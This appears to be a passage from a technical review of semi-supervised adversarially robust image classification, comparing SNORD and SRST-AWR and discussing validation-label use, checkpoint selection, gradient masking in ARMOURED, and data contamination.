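| 22.5 | 99% | 95% | |
| 45 (50 on TinyImageNet-200) | 99% | 97% | 88% |
| 100 | | | 96% |

In every row with more than one result, the dataset with more classes has the lower share. With 4.5 labels per class, CIFAR-100's share is 17 points below CIFAR-10's, even though CIFAR-100 has ten times as many labelled images.

The teacher has a harder task when there are more classes. A CIFAR-100 image has 99 wrong classes, compared with nine for CIFAR-10, and some of them look much like the right one. FixMatch also has fewer unlabelled images of each class to learn from, 450 on average instead of 4,500. With 4,000 labels, Yang and colleagues trained FixMatch teachers to 95.87% accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 64.82% on CIFAR-100. Part of that gap comes from CIFAR-100 having 40 labels per class instead of 400.

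The student loses less robust accuracy than one might expect from these error rates. With 5% of the CIFAR-100 labels, more than 40% of the pseudo-labels from Wu and colleagues' teacher were wrong, yet SNORD reached 95% of TRADES's robust accuracy. A plausible explanation is that robust models succeed mainly on easy images. TRADES with all the labels classifies only a quarter of CIFAR-100 test images correctly under AutoAttack, and a teacher that is right 60% of the time may still label nearly all such easy images correctly.

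This would also explain why SNORD loses more standard accuracy than robust accuracy, since standard accuracy depends on harder images too. Stronger supervised methods such as ADR probably gain their extra accuracy on harder images, where the teacher is less reliable, so the gap should widen as supervised methods improve. Researchers could test the explanation by comparing the teacher's accuracy on the test images that TRADES classifies correctly under attack with its accuracy on the rest. If the two were similar, the explanation would be wrong.

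## How many labels the experiments use, and how far they reach

SNORD's results with 45 labels also depend on about 5,000 validation labels. Wu and colleagues choose each checkpoint by its PGD-20 accuracy on the 5,000 CIFAR images they set aside for validation, and measuring that accuracy requires the true label of every image.

| Training labels | Validation labels | Total | Share of all 50,000 images |
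|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5,000 | 5,045 | 10.1% |
| 450 | 5,000 | 5,450 | 10.9% |
| 4,500 | 5,000 | 9,500 | 19.0% |

At the smallest budget, the validation set has 111 times as many labels as the training set. On TinyImageNet-200, Wu and colleagues use the official validation set of 10,000 images, which doubles the number of labels they use at the 10% budget.

### Labels used outside training

Validation labels have much less influence than training labels. Choosing one of 200 checkpoints conveys at most log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits about the validation set, whereas 5,000 ten-class labels contain about 16,600 bits. The student with 45 labels did learn its classes from those labels and a pool of unlabelled images. Every method in the comparison had the same advantage, so the validation set does little to explain SNORD's lead over UAT++.

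But the experiment does not show what a developer with only 45 labels would achieve. A developer with 5,045 labels would not train on just 45 of them either. They could train on 4,500 and validate on the remaining 545. SNORD's standard accuracy is 11 points higher with 4,500 training labels than with 45, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is two points higher.

Tuning also uses labels. Wu and colleagues started training the student at epoch 128 of the teacher's training on the CIFAR datasets because the teacher performed satisfactorily by then, which they could only know from labelled images. Yang and colleagues chose SRST-AWR's penalty strength to maximise robust accuracy, settling on 20 for the CIFAR datasets, 15 for SVHN and 8 for STL-10. Someone with a new dataset and few labels would have to guess a value in that range.

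Yang and colleagues say in one account that they chose checkpoints on the test set, and in another that they used a validation set. The test set is more likely, because they keep 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels and use all the remaining training images as unlabelled data, which leaves no training images for validation.

The resulting bias is probably small. If 100 equally good checkpoints had independent random errors of about 0.2 points in their test scores, the best score would exceed the true accuracy by about 0.5 points on average. Successive checkpoints make many of the same mistakes, so the real bias should be smaller. This bias can't explain a five-point lead over RST, but it could be larger than SRST-AWR's 0.16-point lead over fully supervised TRADES if the two methods benefited unequally.

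### Choosing a checkpoint without labels

Checkpoint selection matters because of robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues' model lost about eight points of robust accuracy between its best checkpoint and its last. A developer with 45 labels cannot easily detect such a drop, because a 9 to 1 split leaves only four or five images for validation.

Suppose exactly one of two checkpoints is right on a tenth of the images. The standard error of the difference in their accuracy on $n$ validation images is then about $\sqrt{0.1/n}$, which is 0.45 percentage points with 5,000 images, 1.4 points with 500 and 14 points with five. A few hundred labels would therefore be enough to detect an eight-point fall, but five would be almost useless.

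The simplest way to choose a checkpoint without labels is to keep the last one. How much accuracy this loses depends on the training targets. In the fully labelled experiments of Dong and colleagues, the last checkpoint was 5.9 points worse than the best under AutoAttack with one-hot labels, but only 0.25 points worse with softened labels. SNORD and SRST-AWR also use soft targets, so they might lose little, but with 45 labels the targets are wrong much more often. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues report the accuracy of their last checkpoints.

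Better regularisation could make the last checkpoint safer to use. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) reports that existing data augmentation schemes are quite effective against robust overfitting, and proposes an extra consistency loss as an alternative to more elaborate remedies. Its finding on augmentation is more optimistic than that of Rice and colleagues, who found that no augmentation on its own beat early stopping.

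Another option is to stop at a fixed epoch. Robust accuracy often peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate, which SNORD makes halfway through the student's training. But the best epoch also depends on the amount of data. In *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction*, Ghosh and colleagues counted every 50,000 images as one epoch. Their CIFAR-10 models peaked at about epoch 75 without extra images, 100 with 50,000 extra web images and 185 with 500,000, so a stopping time copied from a smaller dataset would come too early.

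How much robust accuracy a model loses by stopping early depends on the learning-rate schedule. With all 500,000 web images, stopping at epoch 100 instead of 200 reduced accuracy under AutoAttack by one point with a stepwise schedule and by 9.4 points with a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually. All these models used every CIFAR-10 label, so we can't infer from these results how much the choice of checkpoint matters with few labels.

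SRST-AWR's weight averaging makes choosing the wrong checkpoint somewhat less harmful. By epoch 200, the running average covers about 150 epochs, so neighbouring checkpoints are nearly identical. If the network overfits for a long time, though, the average gradually includes more of the overfitted weights.

A developer could also measure the student's agreement with its teacher. They would set aside some unlabelled images, attack them, and keep the checkpoint whose predictions most often match the teacher's labels for the unaltered images. If the teacher is wrong on a share η of the images, the agreement is

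$$A = (1-\eta)\,r + \eta\,s$$

where $r$ is the student's robust accuracy on the images that the teacher labels correctly, and $s$ is how often the student repeats the teacher's mistakes under attack.

With $η$ = 0.15 and $s$ = 0.1, a fall in $r$ from 50% to 42% lowers the agreement from 44.0% to 37.2%, which is easy to detect with thousands of unlabelled images. The rule can fail if the student also learns the teacher's mistakes. With $η$ = 0.4, if $r$ falls by the same amount but $s$ rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the agreement increases by 3.2 points, so the developer would choose the worse checkpoint. The rule is thus least reliable with a poor teacher, and a developer with very few labels is likely to have one.

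### Which images carry the labels

With four or five labels per class, results can depend heavily on which images are labeled. Suppose a fifth of the images in each CIFAR-10 class are of an unusual kind, such as cats photographed from behind. Four randomly chosen images would include none of that kind 41% of the time, and five would include none 33% of the time. With 45 labels in all, the unusual kind would be missing from the labeled images of three or four of the ten classes on average. With 225 labels per class, it would almost never be missing.

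FixMatch may still learn the unusual kind from unlabelled images, but only if it first assigns those images to the right class. If it assigns them to the wrong class, it trains on that error. A small difference in the labelled images can therefore lead to a large difference in the trained teacher.

*C-Score* measures this variation in ordinary semi-supervised training, without attacks. In its experiments, FixMatch with 40 CIFAR-10 labels reached a mean accuracy of 71.34% over five random seeds, with a standard deviation of 4.31 points. SNORD's robust student reached 71.71% with 45 labels. Adversarial training normally lowers standard accuracy, so SNORD's teacher was probably better than the average FixMatch model in *C-Score*, because of longer training, a favourable seed or both.

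A spread of this size would make SNORD's result with 45 labels quite uncertain. About 66% of that student's correct answers stay correct under AutoAttack. If the student's standard accuracy varied as much as FixMatch's accuracy and this percentage stayed the same, its robust accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. SNORD leads DynACL++ by 2.85 points with 45 labels, based on one run of each method. Its 36-point lead over UAT++ is far too large to come from chance.

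Wu and colleagues ran a second seed with 5% of the labels, but this cannot settle whether results depend on which images are labeled when labels are scarcer, because 225 labels per class are enough to represent even fairly rare kinds of image. Five or ten draws of 45 labels per class would be much more informative. Yang and colleagues repeated their experiments three times, but never with fewer than 50 labels per class on CIFAR-10.

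Part of the variation comes from FixMatch neglecting some classes. The *C-Score* experiments track this with the class concentration index, which compares the average predicted class probabilities $\bar p_c$ with an even spread over $K$ classes:

$$\mathrm{CCI} = \sum_{c=1}^{K}\bar p_c\log\frac{\bar p_c}{1/K}$$

The index is zero if the model predicts every class equally often, and log(10/9), or 0.105, if a ten-class model never predicts one class and predicts the other nine equally often. FixMatch with 40 labels had an average index of 0.143, so its predictions were about as uneven as those of a model that never predicts one class. FlexMatch, which adjusts the confidence threshold for each class, had an index of 0.018 and a mean accuracy of 79.19%. Replacing FixMatch with FlexMatch might therefore help SNORD most when it uses the fewest labels.

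Developers can compute this index without labels, but it only works as a warning if they know roughly how common each class is. CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of every class, but a real collection may not, so uneven predictions there might be correct.

### Class balance requires labels too

Wu and colleagues choose the labelled images so that the number per class differs by at most one. With 45 labels on CIFAR-10, five classes get four images and five get five. Balancing the classes this way is standard practice in semi-supervised research, but it requires knowing the class of every image before deciding which to label.

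A developer who labels 45 random CIFAR-10 images has about an 8% chance of missing at least one class and about a 40% chance of having a class with at most one image. To get at least four images of every class, they would have to label about 76 images on average.

Labelling takes more work if some classes are rare. When a class makes up 1% of the collection, finding four examples means labelling 400 random images on average, so a benchmark with four labels per class understates the work of labelling an unbalanced collection. A text search or a model such as CLIP could find likely examples with less labelling, but might return only the most typical images of each class.

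### ARMOURED and gradient masking

The strength of the test attack affects claims about training with few labels as much as the number of labels does. The clearest example is *ARMOURED* (Lu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021), which looked better than SRST-AWR under seven-step PGD but much worse under AutoAttack. It trains several networks at once and uses their agreement to choose pseudo-labels. It also penalises similarity between the networks, so that an adversarial example made for one is less likely to fool the others.

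One of these penalties borrows from determinantal point processes, a family of probability models that favour sets of dissimilar items. For two items with similarity $c$, such a model scores the pair by a determinant:

$$\det\begin{pmatrix}1 & c\\ c & 1\end{pmatrix} = 1-c^2$$

The score is 0.19 at $c$ = 0.9 and 0.99 at $c$ = 0.1, so training to increase it makes the networks less alike. ARMOURED does not need adversarial examples during training, but the version in Yang and colleagues' comparison adds adversarial training.

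That version's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 20 points lower under AutoAttack than under seven-step PGD. On SVHN, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, its accuracy fell from 62.10% to 23.35%, while SRST-AWR's fell only from 81.19% to 78.21%. Yang and colleagues took ARMOURED's scores from its original paper because its code was not available.

In a simple case of gradient masking, a classifier's score stays constant until a colour value reaches 0.51, then drops sharply and changes the predicted class. For an image with a value of 0.50, the gradient is zero, so PGD does not move, but an attacker who tried raising the value by 0.01 would succeed. An ensemble can produce a milder version of this problem. If its networks respond to a change in opposite ways, their gradients partly cancel, and the combined gradient may poorly predict the effect of larger changes. This could plausibly explain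 ARMOURED's fall, but only examining its gradients could confirm it.

AutoAttack exposes many such models, partly because one of its attacks, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients. But it runs the same four attacks on every model, and some models can resist the gradient attacks without being robust. Putting a small trained network in front of an ordinary classifier can have this effect. Researchers can also design an adaptive attack for a particular defence after studying how it works. Against ARMOURED, for example, they could attack each network separately, combine the resulting perturbations and keep any that fool the whole ensemble.

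SNORD and SRST-AWR show less sign of masking. With 45 labels, SNORD's accuracy falls from 50.07% under PGD-20 to 47.12% under AutoAttack. Fully supervised TRADES also loses about three points in Yang and colleagues' experiments. Both methods also produce a single network with no special step at test time, which gives an adaptive attack fewer weaknesses to target.

Researchers could check whether an attack is working by raising its budget, which takes little compute. An attacker who may change every colour value by up to 128/255 can turn any image into the same uniform grey, so no CIFAR-10 classifier can have a true robust accuracy above 10% at that budget. If a model scores well above 10%, the attack is failing.

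### SNORD and SRST-AWR

SNORD and SRST-AWR both train a student on soft labels from a FixMatch teacher, but neither of the papers that introduced them compares the two. Wu and colleagues, who introduced SNORD, do not cite SRST-AWR, which appeared a year earlier, and their comparisons at 45 labels include no other method with a FixMatch teacher. The published AutoAttack accuracies at similar numbers of labels are as follows.

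| Dataset | SNORD's labels | SNORD | SRST-AWR's labels | SRST-AWR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 450 | 49.47% | 500 | 50.76% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,500 | 49.14% | 4,000 | 51.72% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,250 | 23.42% | 2,000 | 16.77% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4,500 | 23.94% | 4,000 | 25.58% |

SRST-AWR leads in three of the four rows, but it uses a WideResNet-28-5 for CIFAR-10 and a WideResNet-28-8 for CIFAR-100, while SNORD uses a ResNet-18. It also trains on 50,000 images instead of 45,000 and averages its weights. The choice of network can change the result by more than any of SRST-AWR's leads. When Yang and colleagues used a narrower WideResNet-28-2 for the comparison with ARMOURED, SRST-AWR reached 47.41% on CIFAR-10, more than four points below its main result.

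Comparing each method with TRADES trained on all the labels with the same network removes some of this difference. With about 500 labels, SNORD is 0.6 points behind its TRADES reference and SRST-AWR is 1.0 point behind. With about 4,000, SNORD is 1.0 point behind its reference and SRST-AWR matches its own. These differences are too small, and the settings too different, to tell which method is better on CIFAR-10.

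The CIFAR-100 results are harder to reconcile. When the labels are halved from about 4,000 to 2,000, SNORD loses half a point but SRST-AWR loses almost nine, and SRST-AWR's standard accuracy drops from 54.25% to 33.65%. The two methods train their teachers with the same algorithm, so one would expect similar losses. SRST-AWR may depend more than SNORD on the teacher's accuracy, since it uses the teacher's probabilities to weight the penalty as well as to set the targets. Another possibility is that its teacher trained badly with 2,000 labels. Testing both methods with the same teacher and network would distinguish these explanations.

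### Unlabelled images from other sources

In the main CIFAR experiments, the unlabelled images are the rest of the training set with the labels removed. People had already checked that every image belonged to one of the classes, and the classes are equally common. The unlabelled images therefore match the test set far better than newly collected images would.

Web images are a harder test, but a classifier trained on all the CIFAR-10 labels had filtered the ones that Uesato and colleagues used.

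The *C-Score* experiments test contamination without such a filter. They add 50,000 images from another dataset to the 50,000 unlabelled CIFAR-10 images and train FixMatch with 40 labels.

| Added images | FixMatch accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.34% | 4.31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.53% | 2.11 |
| STL-10 | 63.36% | 5.85 |
| SVHN | 70.51% | 5.60 |

Images that resemble CIFAR-10 do more harm than SVHN's house numbers do. The STL-10 result is the most worrying, because nine of that dataset's ten classes also appear in CIFAR-10. Collecting images of the right classes is evidently not enough if they come from a different source. The SVHN result offers limited reassurance, because results vary enough between seeds that a loss of several points could go undetected.

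The added images pass the teacher's confidence threshold only 2% to 3% as often as CIFAR-10 images do, so most are left out of its training. SNORD's student trains on every unlabelled image without a threshold, so contamination that barely affects the teacher could still affect the student. If half the pool were house numbers, half of the student's unlabelled images would have meaningless labels.

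A developer could use the concentration index to detect this problem before training the student. The index rose from 0.143 to 0.552 when SVHN images of house numbers were added. It would be 0.63 if a teacher predicted the ten classes equally often on CIFAR-10 images but assigned every house number to the same class. The rise may therefore reflect only how the teacher labels the house numbers, not worse labeling of CIFAR-10 images. The index would still be useful in that case, because the house numbers are the images a developer should remove.

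### Larger datasets, other attacks and medical images

SNORD's largest test uses TinyImageNet-200, whose images are 64 × 64 pixels. Wu and colleagues compare SNORD only with UAT++ on this dataset, because earlier work on robust pretraining had avoided datasets of that size.

Full ImageNet has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, 12.8 times as many images as TinyImageNet-200. SNORD took 3.5 days on TinyImageNet-200, so the same number of epochs on ImageNet would take about 45 days on one graphics card, even with the images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. Labeling 10% of the images would require 128,000 labels. With 200 classes, SNORD needed more than 10% of the labels to reach 90% of TRADES's robust accuracy, so its success with 45 labels on ten classes is little evidence of how well it would work on 1,000 classes.

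Most few-label results also cover only one kind of attack, small changes to every colour value, but Gowal and colleagues tested BYORL with 500 labels against an attacker with a Euclidean budget of 128/255 as well. That attacker could change 16 colour values by 32 levels each, four times what the usual rule permits for a single value, so a student trained only under the usual rule has no practice with such changes. Ghosh and colleagues found that their image selection worked under the same Euclidean budget, but they used all the CIFAR-10 labels. The papers that introduced SNORD and SRST-AWR report no results for Euclidean attacks, rotations or printed patches.

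The chest X-ray experiment by Ghosh and colleagues comes closest to an application, but it is too small to support firm conclusions. Their labelled collection has 852 images, and the test set is 20% of these, about 170 images. Using a tenth of the unlabelled X-rays gave 56% robust accuracy when their method selected the images and 53% when they were selected at random. Using all the unlabelled X-rays gave 58%.

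With 170 test images, the standard error of a score of 58% is 3.8 points, and the three-point gain over random selection is about five images. Ghosh and colleagues also report each model's score at its best epoch, which was 36 for the selected tenth and 60 for the full set. Choosing the best of many epochs on so few images can raise a score by several points.

Half of the labelled X-rays are positive, compared with 73% of the unlabelled ones, a mismatch that the CIFAR experiments don't have. A method that assumes equal class proportions could therefore mislabel many images. The X-ray training set also has about 340 labels per class, far more than SNORD's smallest budgets. Each positive label required a laboratory test for the virus, so training with fewer labels would save work in medicine, but a validation set of 5,000 labelled images would be unrealistic.
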